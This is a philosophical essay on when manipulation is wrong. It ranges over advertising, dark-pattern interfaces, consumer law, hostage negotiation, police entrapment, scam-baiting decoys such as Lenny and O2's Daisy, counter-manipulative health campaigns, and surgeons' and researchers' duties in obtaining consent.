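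People can accept an appeal to their feelings without caring who profits. Sunstein retells a scene from the television series *Mad Men* in which Don Draper pitches an advertising campaign for a Kodak slide projector. He shows pictures of his own once-happy family, talks about nostalgia, and calls the machine a carousel that takes us back to a place where we were loved. The pitch is very emotional, but the projector is for looking at old family pictures. A customer could understand how the pitch worked on him and still want the projector. By contrast, if a beer ad hints that people who drink the beer have more friends, its effect depends on a connection that most drinkers would reject if they thought about it.

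### Suits before sweaters

Two of Gibert's examples of innocent manipulation come from shops. In one, a saleswoman takes a customer to the suits first, so that their high prices will make him willing to pay more for a sweater. In the other, a shop hires attractive staff to increase sales.

Suppose the suits cost $900 and Irving then buys a sweater for $120, although he would have thought $80 was plenty if he had started with the sweaters. Gibert again assumes there is no substantial harm. The extra $40 may not be substantial to Irving, but it is still a loss, and nothing outweighs it. The shop gains only what Irving loses, and the saleswoman could have told him why the sweater was worth $120 instead.

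Parmer would appeal to a shared convention here, as he does for negotiation. But someone shopping at fixed prices isn't bargaining, and he may well think the saleswoman is there to help him find something that fits. A convention can exempt her only if customers know about it and accept it, and whether they do is partly an empirical question. In *Defining the Boundaries of Marketing Influence*, Leszczyńska used short fictional cases in an experiment to test which online marketing practices people find morally acceptable, and proposed public norms as a benchmark for consumer law.

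The saleswoman has to show Irving something first, but whether he can complain depends on why she starts with suits. The encyclopedia illustrates this well with a packed subway train, where Jones can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. If the saleswoman starts with suits because people choose ties and sweaters to go with them, Irving has no complaint. If she does it only so that $120 will seem cheap, he has a small one. It would be larger if he had told her he was out of work and needed something for an interview, because then he would be relying on her advice.

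Hiring attractive staff is easier to excuse. Irving can see what they look like, and the shop isn't using any special knowledge of him. If he buys a scarf because he enjoyed talking to a handsome assistant, it is hard to say what he could object to. Applicants rejected for their looks have a much better complaint, but it isn't about manipulation. The practice is harder to excuse if the manager tells the staff to flirt with lonely customers, who may mistake the interest for friendship.

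### Sher's framework

In *A Framework for Assessing Immorally Manipulative Marketing Tactics* (2011), Shlomo Sher tries to give marketers a test they can apply themselves. On his account, a tactic is manipulative if the marketer intends it to motivate people by undermining what the marketer believes is their normal way of making decisions, either by deceiving them or by playing on what the marketer believes is a vulnerability. Such a tactic is impermissible unless "redemptive" moral considerations outweigh what is objectionable about it. Sher therefore holds a version of the view that manipulation is pro tanto wrong.

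A health agency might run an ad that exaggerates how soon smoking damages the skin, because it knows that teenagers care more about their looks than about cancer. The ad is manipulative on Sher's test because it deceives them. Preventing cancer is a serious reason to run the ad, but the agency would need to show that the truth about smoking and skin wouldn't have worked about as well.

The economist Philip Nelson argued that even if advertising overrides people's autonomy, it leaves them better off. He reasoned that a company with a good product gains more by advertising, because satisfied customers come back, so heavily advertised products tend to be good. Crisp rejects this argument. The argument has some force for soap, which people buy every month, but very little for a timeshare or a funeral, which they may buy only once.

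Because Sher's test depends on what the marketer believes, it still applies when a tactic fails, and someone who honestly thinks he is informing people isn't to blame under it. One weak point is the word "normal". If nearly everyone judges a price against the last one they saw, the saleswoman who shows suits first is using Irving's normal way of deciding rather than undermining it. The test also has trouble with marketers who have no beliefs about why a tactic works. A company can try 40 versions of a web page on its visitors and keep whichever sells the most. Nobody there intends to exploit a weakness, but the winning page may still exploit one. Klenk's account handles this case better, since it defines a manipulator as someone who doesn't care whether his influence reveals reasons to the target.

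### Does everyone know it is an advertisement?

Advertisers can argue that adults know what ads are for and so accept the attempt to persuade them, but knowing about something isn't the same as consenting to it. Travellers can know that there are pickpockets at the station without agreeing to be robbed. Ads are also hard to avoid for anyone who takes a bus or reads the news.

Another of Aylsworth's examples is closer to real consent. Samantha asks a hypnotist to make her stop smoking and doesn't mind how he does it. People who download a language app and let it nag them about their daily streak have arguably given similar consent, but a person who walks past a billboard has not.

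Still, her knowledge makes a moral difference because it lets her protect herself. She doesn't believe a billboard that says a car will change her life, but she would be much less careful if a friend told her the same thing. Her knowledge doesn't mean she has waived her claim against being manipulated, but it makes many ads less manipulative because they no longer trick her. This defence depends on her ability to use what she knows.

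A task force of the American Psychological Association concluded in 2004 that children under about eight don't understand that ads are meant to persuade, and it recommended restricting advertising aimed at them. A five-year-old who sees a cartoon tiger praise a cereal takes the praise as information about the cereal. Aylsworth defends some manipulative advertising, but he says his defence doesn't cover people who can't reflect on their desires in even a minimally rational way, a group that he thinks probably includes young children.

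A gambling addict may understand that the free $20 bet in his inbox is meant to get him gambling again, and may even despise the company for sending it. Understanding this doesn't help him much, because the offer works on a craving that he would get rid of if he could. If the company sent the offer because it saw in its records that he stopped a week ago, it is using his addiction against his decision to quit.

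Hidden advertising keeps people from knowing that someone is trying to sell them something. In 2006 a couple called Jim and Laura wrote a blog about driving across America and staying overnight in Walmart car parks. Readers later learned that a group backed by Walmart had paid for the trip. Even a sceptical adult had no reason to be on guard, since she thought she was reading about a holiday. Followers are in the same position when someone recommends a face cream without mentioning that the manufacturer paid her.

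### How much advertising changes what people buy

Phillips's view that critics overestimate advertising has held up well for ordinary ads. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman estimated the effect of television advertising on the sales of 288 brands. For the median brand, doubling advertising would raise sales by only about 1%. They couldn't distinguish two-thirds of the effects from zero, and more than 80% of the brands would have made more money by advertising slightly less. The effects of online ads are hard even to measure, because people's spending varies so much anyway. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao (2015) analysed 25 large experiments, most of which reached millions of customers, and found that companies could rarely tell whether a campaign had paid for itself.

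These results are evidence against the idea that a commercial can create an irresistible craving. But they don't refute Lippke, because comparing one brand's sales in weeks with more and fewer ads can't show whether ads for all brands together make people want more things.

The design of a web page can have a far larger effect. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested "dark patterns", which are interfaces designed to confuse or manipulate users or to make it hard for them to say what they want. They asked large samples of American adults about themselves and about privacy, then told them they were at high risk of identity theft and offered them a protection plan that was free at first but had monthly charges later.

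One group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the page recommended accepting, and anyone who wanted to decline had to click through more screens and give a reason. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people couldn't skip immediately, and then a confusing question about whether they really wanted to decline.

| Version of the offer | Share who accepted | Extra acceptances per 1,000 people |
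|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% | – |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 145 |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 306 |

The plan didn't exist, nobody paid anything, and the researchers explained this at the end. Some of those who accepted might have cancelled before a real company charged them, but the difference from television advertising is still very large.

The mild version is in some ways more worrying. It more than doubled the number of people who accepted, but didn't provoke the anger that the aggressive version did, so a company using it would risk little backlash from customers. Less educated people were also significantly more susceptible to it. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues describe sceptics who think that governments needn't intervene because motivated consumers can protect themselves. That is harder to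 believe when people don't resent a design, perhaps because they don't notice its effect.

### Small effects on very many people

An ad that has little effect on the average viewer can still wrong some viewers. Suppose that 20 million people see a misleading ad for a $50 gadget and that one in 10,000 buys it because of the ad. The average loss is half a cent per viewer, but about 2,000 people have lost $50 each, and each of them has the same complaint as a customer whom a salesman misled face to face. If the ad were for online gambling, a few of the 2,000 might lose their savings, even if the average loss were still small.

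A misleading page sometimes has only a tiny effect on each customer. The company still has to justify the total effect, because it chooses the page once for all its customers. Similarly, a bank that secretly took one cent from each of 20 million accounts would have stolen $200,000, and it could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody would miss a cent.

When a sales tactic costs many customers a little money each, the small wrongs don't add up to one grave wrong, because no customer has been treated as badly as Othello. But the number of customers does affect whether the tactic is proportionate, since the company has to weigh their total loss against whatever good the tactic does. Spreading the loss also affects who should respond. Complaining about a few dollars isn't worth a customer's time, so if anyone is going to stop the company, it will probably have to be a regulator.

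### Where consumer law draws the line

American law allows a good deal of exaggeration. The Federal Trade Commission regards a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Vague boasting, which lawyers call puffery, doesn't meet this test because no reasonable buyer relies on it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that a pizza company's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", was puffery when it stood alone. Customers could have relied on a specific false claim, such as that the company's sauce contained half as much salt as a rival's. European Union law also permits exaggerated statements that nobody is meant to take literally.

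The legal line is thus close to the one between bluffing about one's lowest price and inventing a rival bidder. It depends on what people reasonably rely on, and a true statement can cross it. Sunstein imagines a seller of "natural" pain medication who truthfully mentions dozens of satisfied customers, though no evidence shows that the product works. He also describes a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. Since May 2025, an FTC rule has required American hotels and sellers of event tickets to include compulsory fees in their advertised prices.

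The FTC judges ads aimed at children by what a child would reasonably understand. It can also act against a practice that misleads nobody, if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has said that a small harm to many people can count as substantial, which rightly leaves room to act against a bank that takes a cent from everybody.

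The FTC's largest case about interface design ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion. The agency had accused Amazon of signing people up for its Prime subscription without their proper consent and of making it hard to leave. Cancelling had involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and Amazon's staff had named the process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Of the money, $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each, an amount few of them would have gone to court over.

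## Manipulating criminals, scammers and other wrongdoers

Manipulation is easier to defend when its target is committing a crime than when the target has done nothing wrong, like the customers who struggled to cancel Amazon Prime. Gibert's negotiator, who plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity, might tell him that only a coward hides behind hostages and that a man with any courage would walk out of the front door. Few people would object to her doing this, but there are at least three explanations of why it is permissible.

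### Outweighing, forfeiture and defence

Perhaps the hostages' lives outweigh the wrong of manipulating the hostage-taker. Or perhaps he forfeited his claim not to be manipulated when he took hostages, so there is no wrong to outweigh. A third explanation, from the ethics of self-defence, is that we may protect people from an unjust attack by the least harmful means likely to work, and wounding a man's pride is much less harmful than shooting him. On this explanation, the threat he poses justifies the manipulation, whether or not he is to blame for that threat.

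| Why the negotiator may manipulate him | Does she owe him an apology or compensation? | Must she use an honest method if it would work as well? |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages' lives outweigh the wrong | Possibly, as for a broken promise | Yes |
| He has forfeited his claim | No | No |
| She is defending the hostages | No, if the manipulation was necessary | Yes, since manipulating him would then be unnecessary |

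Suppose the man is tired and asks what sentence he is facing. The negotiator knows that a truthful answer would bring him out, but she is enjoying herself, so she keeps talking about cowardice until he surrenders. That seems wrong, and simple forfeiture can't explain why. Negotiators often have honest methods. Wells's *Transitions in Negotiation* describes training models built on rapport, and a common tactic called a "reality check", in which the negotiator challenges a cornered robber to think about what he set out to do that morning.

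If the taunt was necessary, though, it would be odd for her to visit him in prison and apologise for it. She should correct any lie that still troubles him, such as the claim that his brother is ashamed of him, but only because the lie now hurts him for no purpose. So the defensive explanation fits the hostage taker best. Someone who believes in forfeiture can reach the same verdicts by saying that the hostage taker forfeits only his claim against manipulation needed to stop him. Haeg relies on a similar idea in *Entrapment and Manipulation*, where he says that people can become liable to treatment that would normally wrong them if it is necessary to prevent their wrongdoing.

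The two explanations still differ about people who are dangerous but blameless. A man in a psychotic episode might hold his neighbours at knifepoint because he believes they are demons. He has forfeited nothing, since forfeiture requires wrongdoing, but surely the negotiator may play along with his delusion to get the knife from him. Wells notes that most crisis incidents are suicide interventions, in which the person usually threatens nobody else. Any manipulation in those cases has to be justified by the person's own good, as it was when Irving kept Tonya away from her abusive partner.

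Other people caught up in the crisis may still have a claim not to be manipulated, even if it is outweighed. Suppose the negotiator falsely tells the hostage taker's mother that the police are about to storm the building, so that she will sound desperate when she pleads with him on the phone. The lie may be justified if nothing else would work, but because the mother is neither a wrongdoer nor a threat, she is owed an apology and perhaps payment for counselling.

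### Why should he lose this right?

Gibert doesn't think forfeiture explains much. She asks why a man who takes hostages should lose his right not to have his reasoning made worse, when it would be more natural for him to lose a right more closely related to the crime, such as a right not to have his immediate plans thwarted. She also asks against whom he has lost the right.

Parmer returns to his comparison with arrest, which raises the same questions. The police could stop the man by disarming him and holding him just long enough to free the hostages. Instead they lock him up, which does far more than stop his plan, and nobody finds it puzzling that he has lost his right not to be locked up. Parmer expects a general theory of how a society should deal with wrongdoing to supply the details.

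This shows that Gibert's questions aren't unique to manipulation, but it doesn't answer them. Statutes and courts also determine who may arrest someone and how long they may hold him, while no written rules set how far a negotiator may play on a hostage-taker's insecurities. A better answer is that the hostage-taker's reasoning is closely connected with his crime. The hostages are in danger because he is still deciding whether to shoot, so anyone who wants to stop him without physical force has to influence that decision. If he has no right to carry out the threat, it is hard to see why he should have a right to deliberate about it undisturbed.

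### How much a wrongdoer forfeits

Even a hostage taker keeps most of his rights. A negotiator may play on his pride to get the hostages released, but not to get him to sell her his car cheaply. The hostages, or his sister over the phone, could fairly use the same tactic to secure the release. A radio presenter could not fairly call him and provoke him to make a good broadcast, because his crime doesn't give everyone the right to manipulate him for any purpose.

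What a wrongdoer has done also limits how far anyone may go in manipulating him. If shame would work on a hostage taker, the negotiator shouldn't tell him that his daughter has died. Someone who merely refuses to leave a shop at closing time has forfeited very little, and the manager should probably just keep asking. Faure (2015) calls the question of how far to go in deceiving hostage takers an impossible moral dilemma. He is writing about cases in which captors hold people in an unknown place, sometimes for years. In those cases, a discovered lie could ruin the only line of communication, which is a reason for honesty even if the captors have no right to it.

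This justification for manipulation lasts only as long as the danger. Once the hostage-taker is in handcuffs, nobody needs to exploit his masculinity to save the hostages, and a detective who wants a confession has to find some other justification. Nor does the justification apply to a burglar who served his sentence ten years ago. His neighbours may lock their doors, but they can't justify tricking him out of a job by saying that he gave up his rights when he broke into a house.

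### Stings

The hostage taker had already committed a crime when the negotiator began to manipulate him, but the target of a police sting may not have. If officers talk someone into a crime, they can't use that crime to justify the manipulation, because he had not forfeited any protection against it when they started.

Some stings avoid this problem. The Blog of the APA's *The Possible World Defense* (2019) describes one in which an FBI agent posed as a wife whose husband refused to give her a get, a Jewish religious divorce. The agent was after a group of rabbis who were already in the business of having reluctant husbands tortured until they agreed.

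During Prohibition, a government agent asked Sorrells, a North Carolina man who didn't drink, to get him whiskey, according to Police Magazine. Sorrells refused, but the agent kept asking and played on his sympathy for an old comrade from the war, until Sorrells went to a bootlegger and brought back half a gallon. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1932, distinguishing officers who merely offer an opportunity for crime from those who implant the idea of it.

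Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022), in *Entrapment, temptation and virtue testing*, distinguish procuring a crime from merely creating an opportunity for it. An officer procures a crime if she brings it about by communicating with the target in a way that influences his will, whether by asking, hinting, bribing or threatening. An officer who asks a suspected dealer for drugs and is sold some has procured a crime, while one who leaves a wallet in the street, or walks unsteadily and drops some cash to attract a mugger, has not. They think procurement is harder to justify because it makes the officer a moral ally of the crime. In *What Is the Incoherence Objection to Legal Entrapment?* (2022), they add that her aims conflict, since she is supposed to get people to obey the law but is encouraging one of them to break it.

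Procurement matters, but it can't be the only test. Asking a street dealer for his usual product and pestering a non-drinker for whiskey are both procurement, yet only the second seems seriously unfair. Hill and his colleagues hold that deliberately tempting someone to do wrong is usually justified only if the target would probably have done something at least as bad anyway, and the wrong either will not now happen or will have its harm undone. If we apply these conditions to requests as well, buying from the dealer passes, provided the police keep the drugs. Sorrells's case fails, because nothing suggests that he would have gone to the bootlegger on his own.

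Jeffrey Howard explains the wrong in terms of what we owe others as moral agents. He argues that we must respect what John Rawls called the first moral power, roughly the capacity to understand what justice requires and act on it, and that this gives us a duty not to act in ways we can foresee will make others more likely to do wrong. His account explains well why Sorrells had a complaint even if he was fully responsible for fetching the whiskey.

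But the duty is too broad. A shopkeeper who puts chocolate on open shelves can foresee that more children will steal it, but she doesn't wrong them. *Against Jeffrey Howard on Entrapment* accepts that we should respect each other's moral capacity but denies that this supports such a duty. A narrower duty not to work on someone's will in order to get him to do wrong would achieve most of what Howard wants. It would rule out what the agent who visited Sorrells did without condemning the shopkeeper.

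### Punishing someone who fell for it

Haeg is more interested in why it seems wrong to punish people like Sorrells, who knew what they were doing. We would punish someone whom a real bootlegger had talked into the same thing. Haeg thinks the difference lies in the officer's hidden purpose. Even if everything the agent told Sorrells was true, including that he was a veteran and wanted a drink, he hid that he wanted Sorrells convicted. Haeg counts this as manipulation and argues that punishing the target completes it, much as looking at stolen private photographs adds to the wrong of publishing them.

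To be manipulative in this sense, a person must hide their purpose, and that purpose must be to get the target punished. A man who invents an errand to get his girlfriend to the place where he plans to propose hides his purpose, but he means her no harm. If a driver follows an undercover officer through a red light, the officer has set a bad example, but she wasn't trying to get him fined, so Haeg sees nothing wrong with fining him.

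Haeg accepts that punishment can be justified even after entrapment, for example when the crime had a victim to whom the state owes justice. He also allows stings when there is a significant chance that the target would otherwise have committed a similar or worse crime when the police couldn't easily have caught him. In that case, he says, the target is liable to the manipulation and it doesn't wrong him. A sting using a wallet sticking out of an officer's pocket would pass this test in an area full of pickpockets, but not in a quiet village.

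One difficulty is that a young man hasn't forfeited anything just because a statistical model predicts he will probably steal something this year. It would be safer to require evidence of ongoing crime, as Haeg does when he endorses a similar rule from Grant Stitt and Gene James. Whatever the predictions, passive bait also has the advantage that an honest man who sees the wallet leaves it alone or warns its owner, and is no worse off. Persistent begging can succeed with people who would otherwise have stayed honest, and it may work best on kind people.

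### The American and English tests

*The Concept of Entrapment* (Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, 2017) compares two tests that courts use to decide whether a sting went too far. Under the subjective test, courts ask whether the defendant would have committed the crime without encouragement from the police. Under the objective test, they ask whether the same encouragement would have led someone not already inclined to commit the crime to do so. American federal courts use the subjective test, and their leading modern case is *Jacobson v. United States* (1992).

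In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines of nude photographs of boys, which was legal until Congress changed the law a few months later. Government agents then wrote to him for 26 months in the name of five invented organisations and a fictional pen pal. Some letters presented buying such material as a stand against censorship. He finally ordered an illegal magazine, and the agents arrested him when it arrived. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four, because the prosecution hadn't proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the agents approached him.

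Entrapment isn't a defence in England and Wales, but a judge can exclude the evidence or stop the trial. In *R v Looseley* (2001), someone in a pub had given an undercover officer Looseley's phone number as a source of drugs. The officer rang him and asked for heroin, and Looseley readily supplied it. The House of Lords upheld his conviction. The judges mainly considered whether the police had done more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime, and the officer had behaved like any other customer. In a case they decided at the same time, officers had sold a man cheap cigarettes and kept asking him for heroin, which he had apparently never dealt in. The Lords agreed that the trial judge had been entitled to stop that case.

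The two systems would probably agree about both leading cases. Looseley's quick reply was good evidence that he was already dealing, and 26 months of letters went well beyond an unexceptional opportunity. They are more likely to disagree about an experienced dealer whom the police wear down with threats. His record counts heavily against him under the American test, while an English judge might stop the trial because of what the police did. They could also disagree about a man with no criminal past who agrees to a single polite request that the police had good grounds to make.

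If forfeiture is what justifies manipulating a wrongdoer, a court needs part of each entrapment test. It has to examine the target, because only that can show whether he did something to lose his claim against being manipulated. It also has to examine how the police behaved, because he loses that claim only within limits. An experienced dealer has given up his claim not to have an officer pose as a customer, but not his claim against threats.

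### Wasting a scammer's time

Scam-baiters pretend to fall for frauds, such as calls from strangers claiming to be from their bank, to keep the fraudster busy. The fraudster is already doing wrong, so nobody has to persuade him to do it. Many people scam-bait as a hobby, but telephone companies and researchers have also built automated decoys.

The best known of the early bots built to waste unwanted callers' time is Lenny, a set of recordings of a rambling old man who has trouble hearing and likes to talk about his daughters. In a 2017 study of 200 Lenny calls, Merve Sahin, Marc Relieu and Aurélien Francillon found that callers stayed on the line for about ten minutes on average, and only about 5% said they had noticed they were talking to a recording. In 2023, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney reported that their chatbots kept scammers talking for an average of five minutes,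 and said they were aiming for 40. The British phone company O2 introduced an AI grandmother called Daisy in 2024 and reported that she had kept fraudsters on the phone for 40 minutes at a time.

These figures measure minutes, but the benefit depends on how many people keep their money. Suppose a scammer makes 120 four-minute calls in an eight-hour day, and one call in 240 costs somebody $1,000. Ten minutes with Lenny replaces two and a half calls, which would have cost their recipients a total of about $10 on average. A hobbyist who keeps the scammer talking for an hour saves strangers about $60. The benefit is smaller if the scammer works late to make up the lost time, and nearly disappears if the caller is a program that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

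A small benefit is enough to justify keeping a phone scammer on the line with a recording of someone rambling about their daughters. The scammer loses ten minutes he would have spent on fraud, and he has no claim to an honest conversation with someone he is trying to rob. No honest method would keep him occupied, because telling him that you are wasting his time would end the call, and hanging up would free him to call the next number on his list.

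### When the bait is worse than the scam

The same benefit can't justify much more than that. In 2008 the American radio programme *This American Life* described how scam-baiters persuaded a man in Lagos to travel to Abéché in eastern Chad, not far from the war in Darfur, to collect money that didn't exist. He had tried to cheat them, and he cheated nobody else while he was in Chad, but stranding a man near a war is out of all proportion to that benefit. The baiters also did it partly for fun, and people who perform for an audience have a reason to make each humiliation worse than the last.

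People who try to manipulate scammers can also easily target the wrong person. Scammers often fake their caller ID, so someone who rings back to shout at a fraudster may reach a retired teacher whose number the fraudster used. The people who spoke to Lenny included ordinary telemarketers. A man who sells carpet cleaning by phone may be a nuisance, but he hasn't forfeited what a fraudster has. Wasting ten minutes of his time wrongs him only slightly, if at all. Another reason to prefer mild tactics, then, is that they do little damage when they reach the wrong person.

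Some callers are also victims. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia attract people with false job offers, hold them in guarded compounds and force them to run scams. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office reported estimates of at least 120,000 such people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia. Someone who makes calls because his captors will otherwise beat him has forfeited little or nothing. His calls still threaten other people's savings, so we may waste his time under the defensive explanation. But if his captors also beat him for failing to earn enough, we have to weigh that harm against the $10. A polite decoy is probably still defensible, since anyone who sees through the scam also takes up his time, but it isn't defensible to deliberately get him into trouble with his boss.

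Private stings also risk vigilantism. As an example of entrapment by private citizens, Hill and his colleagues describe a vigilante who poses as a child online and suggests to a suspected child molester that he come and molest her. If he was already looking for a child, he has little to complain about. But the vigilante answers to no judge and may be more eager than a police officer to see guilt in an ambiguous message. If she publishes the wrong man's name, she can't easily undo the harm. She would usually do better to give her evidence to the police, who can check it and get warrants. There is less need to wait for the police with scam calls, because the decoy accuses nobody and the caller can hang up at any time.

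### Manipulating someone who is already being manipulated

Suppose Irving's mother is about to send $30,000 to a man she has met only online, who says he loves her and needs an operation. Irving has shown her articles about romance scams, but she says her case is different. So he falsely tells her that the bank can't make transfers until Monday. Irving is trying to stop a scammer, but he is manipulating the scammer's victim, who has done nothing to forfeit her right not to be manipulated.

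In *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, T. M. Wilkinson defends a similar practice in public health, which he calls counter-manipulation. His main example is a Californian advertisement in which a glamorous man lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman approaches, but the cigarette wilts and she walks away. The advertisement exaggerated the risk of impotence and played on male fears, but tobacco companies had spent years presenting smoking as manly and sexy.

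Wilkinson thinks counter-manipulation may free people from the original manipulation, by reminding them that there is another side or making them suspicious of everyone. Or it may replace one manipulation with another, as when a smoker quits because he has been convinced that smoking will make him impotent. Wilkinson argues that this smoker is no less autonomous than before and is healthier. By contrast, a breast-screening campaign that plays on mothers' guilt can't be defended this way if nobody has been manipulating women into avoiding the test.

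Wilkinson sets several conditions on the argument. The campaign mustn't use worse methods than its opponents, so a cigarette advertisement that shows a cowboy and no words doesn't justify lying about health. Replacing one manipulation with another is also harder to defend if the campaign could have freed people from manipulation instead, or if they would soon have escaped it on their own. And the healthier choice has to be better on balance, which it may not be for someone who gets great pleasure from junk food.

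He admits that he finds the objection that two wrongs don't make a right somewhat persuasive. The objection is stronger than he allows when one manipulation merely replaces another. If two people lie to you in opposite directions and you end up about where you started, your autonomy may be no worse overall, but each of them has still lied to you. The tobacco companies' conduct can't take away the smoker's claim against the health department. At most, the department can argue that his health outweighs that claim or that it is defending him from someone else. Either way, it needs to show that honesty wouldn't have worked.

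Irving's lie about the bank does fairly well by these standards, though he still owes his mother an explanation on Monday. It gives her a weekend to think and doesn't change her beliefs about the man. If Irving had falsely told her that the man was married, he would have replaced one false belief about the man with another.

Honesty may work better in health campaigns than Wilkinson's example suggests. The American "truth" campaign, which began in 2000, told teenagers how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes and what they had concealed. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in smoking among American school students between 1999 and 2002. Its advertisements were emotional and often shocking, but their main message, that tobacco companies were trying to manipulate viewers, was true.

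## Stricter duties for professionals and governments

Many people think manipulation is harder for a health department or a surgeon to justify than for a stranger, because the department works for the smokers it tries to influence and the surgeon works for her patients. But one could also argue that it is easier for professionals to justify, since they often know more than the people they influence and have better motives than most salesmen.

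### What a role changes

A professional or government role can make the existing wrong of manipulation more serious, so that it takes a greater good to outweigh it. The role can also remove a permission that other people have, such as permission to bluff about a price. Or it can add a separate wrong, such as betrayal, that a stranger using the same tactic would not commit.

| Feature of the role | Main effect | Example |
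|---|---|---|
| Clients entrust their interests to the professional | Adds a separate wrong | An adviser scares a widow into buying a fund that pays him commission, which betrays her |
| The professional has expert knowledge | Removes a permission | A dentist may not bluff about whether a tooth needs a crown, because the patient can't check |
| Clients depend on the professional | Removes a permission | A friend may say he'd be hurt if you refused, but a doctor whose care you need may not |
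| The professional has power | Makes the wrong weightier | A manager's guilt trip is harder to resist than a colleague's |
| The official acts in other people's name | Adds a separate wrong | A minister misleads voters from an office that they gave him |

Many professionals have several of these features, but it helps to separate them because a defence may address only one. Suppose the adviser earns no commission and sincerely thinks the fund is best for the widow. He no longer betrays her interests, but he still uses knowledge she can't check to make a decision she hired him only to advise on.

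Fiduciaries' duty to put their clients' interests first doesn't entitle them to manipulate clients for the clients' own good, because someone can entrust her interests to an adviser without handing over her decisions. If she has handed them over, as when a trustee manages her money, the trustee can invest it well and has no need to trick her.

### The surgeon's 90%

Suppose Tonya is considering an operation that 90 out of 100 patients survive. Her surgeon thinks she should have it, so he tells her that it has a 90% survival rate and doesn't mention that 10% of patients die.

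The wording can make a large difference. In 1986, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people imagined choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 82% chose surgery when they read how many patients would survive, but only 56% did when they read the same figures as numbers of deaths. The wording affected experienced doctors about as much as patients. If Tonya is like these people, there is roughly a one in four chance that her answer depends on which figure the surgeon picks.

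A friend who said the same thing to Tonya would only be encouraging her, but she relies on the surgeon for the figures, and he has a duty to obtain her informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) explains that this duty replaced an older ethos in which people often assumed that the doctor knows best. A surgeon who picks his words to get the answer he wants returns to the older practice, even if Tonya signs a form.

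Her consent could still be valid. Faden, Beauchamp and King hold that consent is autonomous only if nobody else substantially controls it, and that some manipulation is mild enough to meet this condition. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, object that this account gives no criteria for which manipulation is too controlling. They suggest that consent fails if someone has deceived the person about something relevant or left her no reasonable alternative. Tonya's consent probably passes this test, since she can work out that 10% die and is free to refuse. But valid consent only makes the operation permissible, and she may still have a complaint about how the surgeon obtained it.

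In a definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill says that manipulation makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that typically aren't in that person's self-interest, or probably aren't in the present context. Even if the operation turns out to be in Tonya's interest, as the surgeon might reply, it typically isn't in anyone's interest to let a choice of words decide whether to have major surgery.

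Barnhill also thinks that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding the feature that makes people suspicious and asking whether it is a problem. Here, the suspicious feature is that the surgeon chose the figure for its effect on Tonya's answer instead of on her understanding. But if she is terrified because her aunt died in an unrelated operation, she may hear "10%" as a death sentence. If the surgeon then starts with the 90 in 100 patients who survive before mentioning the 10 who don't, he is helping her see the risk as it is.

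The surgeon can also influence her honestly by saying, "Out of 100 people like you, 90 survive and 10 die, and in your place I would have the operation." This may persuade her just as well, and she can ask him why he would choose it. If a patient is bleeding and the surgeon has two minutes to get an answer, he might be justified in using whichever wording is most likely to save her, but most operations leave time to give both figures.

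### Recruiting patients for research

Medical researchers have a further reason to steer people into trials, because a trial with too few participants may produce no useful results. Al, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment*, report that recruitment problems accounted for 39% of the terminated trials in an American registry between 2015 and 2017. The people who joined those trials took on burdens with little or no chance that anyone would benefit.

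Mandava and Millum imagine Dr Khan, who is short of volunteers for a trial of a blood pressure drug. A colleague advises him to make patients wait, as though it were a privilege to see him, and then to sit behind his desk in a white coat and stethoscope when he asks them to take part. The colleague says patients will agree because they don't like saying no to doctors.

This seems to be what Mandava and Millum call motivational manipulation, which gets people to act on desires they would reject as reasons if they thought about it. Their example is a Hare Krishna member who hands a passerby a flower and then asks for a donation. They contrast it with deceptive manipulation, such as lying about a drug's side effects, and with circumstantial manipulation, such as inviting a friend to an expensive restaurant and deliberately coming without a wallet.

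Mandava and Millum consider all of these pro tanto wrong, but that is true by definition, since they use "manipulation" only for influence that disrespects autonomy. They also claim that only deceptive manipulation makes consent invalid. The other kinds can be permissible, but only if the outcome is good enough and the researchers have no ethically better way to get consent. This last condition rules out most uses of the white coat. Dr Khan could instead recruit at a second hospital or pay people for their time, and Mandava and Millum think an offer respects a person's autonomy.

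But their account of consent may be too lenient towards doctors. Al and colleagues point out that patients may fear that refusing will damage their care or their relationship with the doctor. If Dr Khan is the only specialist within 100 miles, a patient with this fear may think he has no reasonable alternative, even though nobody has threatened him. Dr Khan should therefore tell patients that refusing won't affect their care, and ideally somebody else would ask them to join the trial. Al and colleagues also say that research teams should avoid paying doctors a "finder's fee" for each patient, since the fee gives doctors a reason to put the trial before the patient.

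Al and colleagues would nevertheless allow some steering. They discuss a trial of a programme to help pregnant women stop smoking, whose website warned that women who didn't enrol might miss out on eight free counselling sessions. This wording exploits loss aversion, our tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it. Together with similar techniques, it nearly tripled enrolment. Al and colleagues propose that ethics committees start by presuming such influences are acceptable if people routinely encounter them in daily life without controversy.

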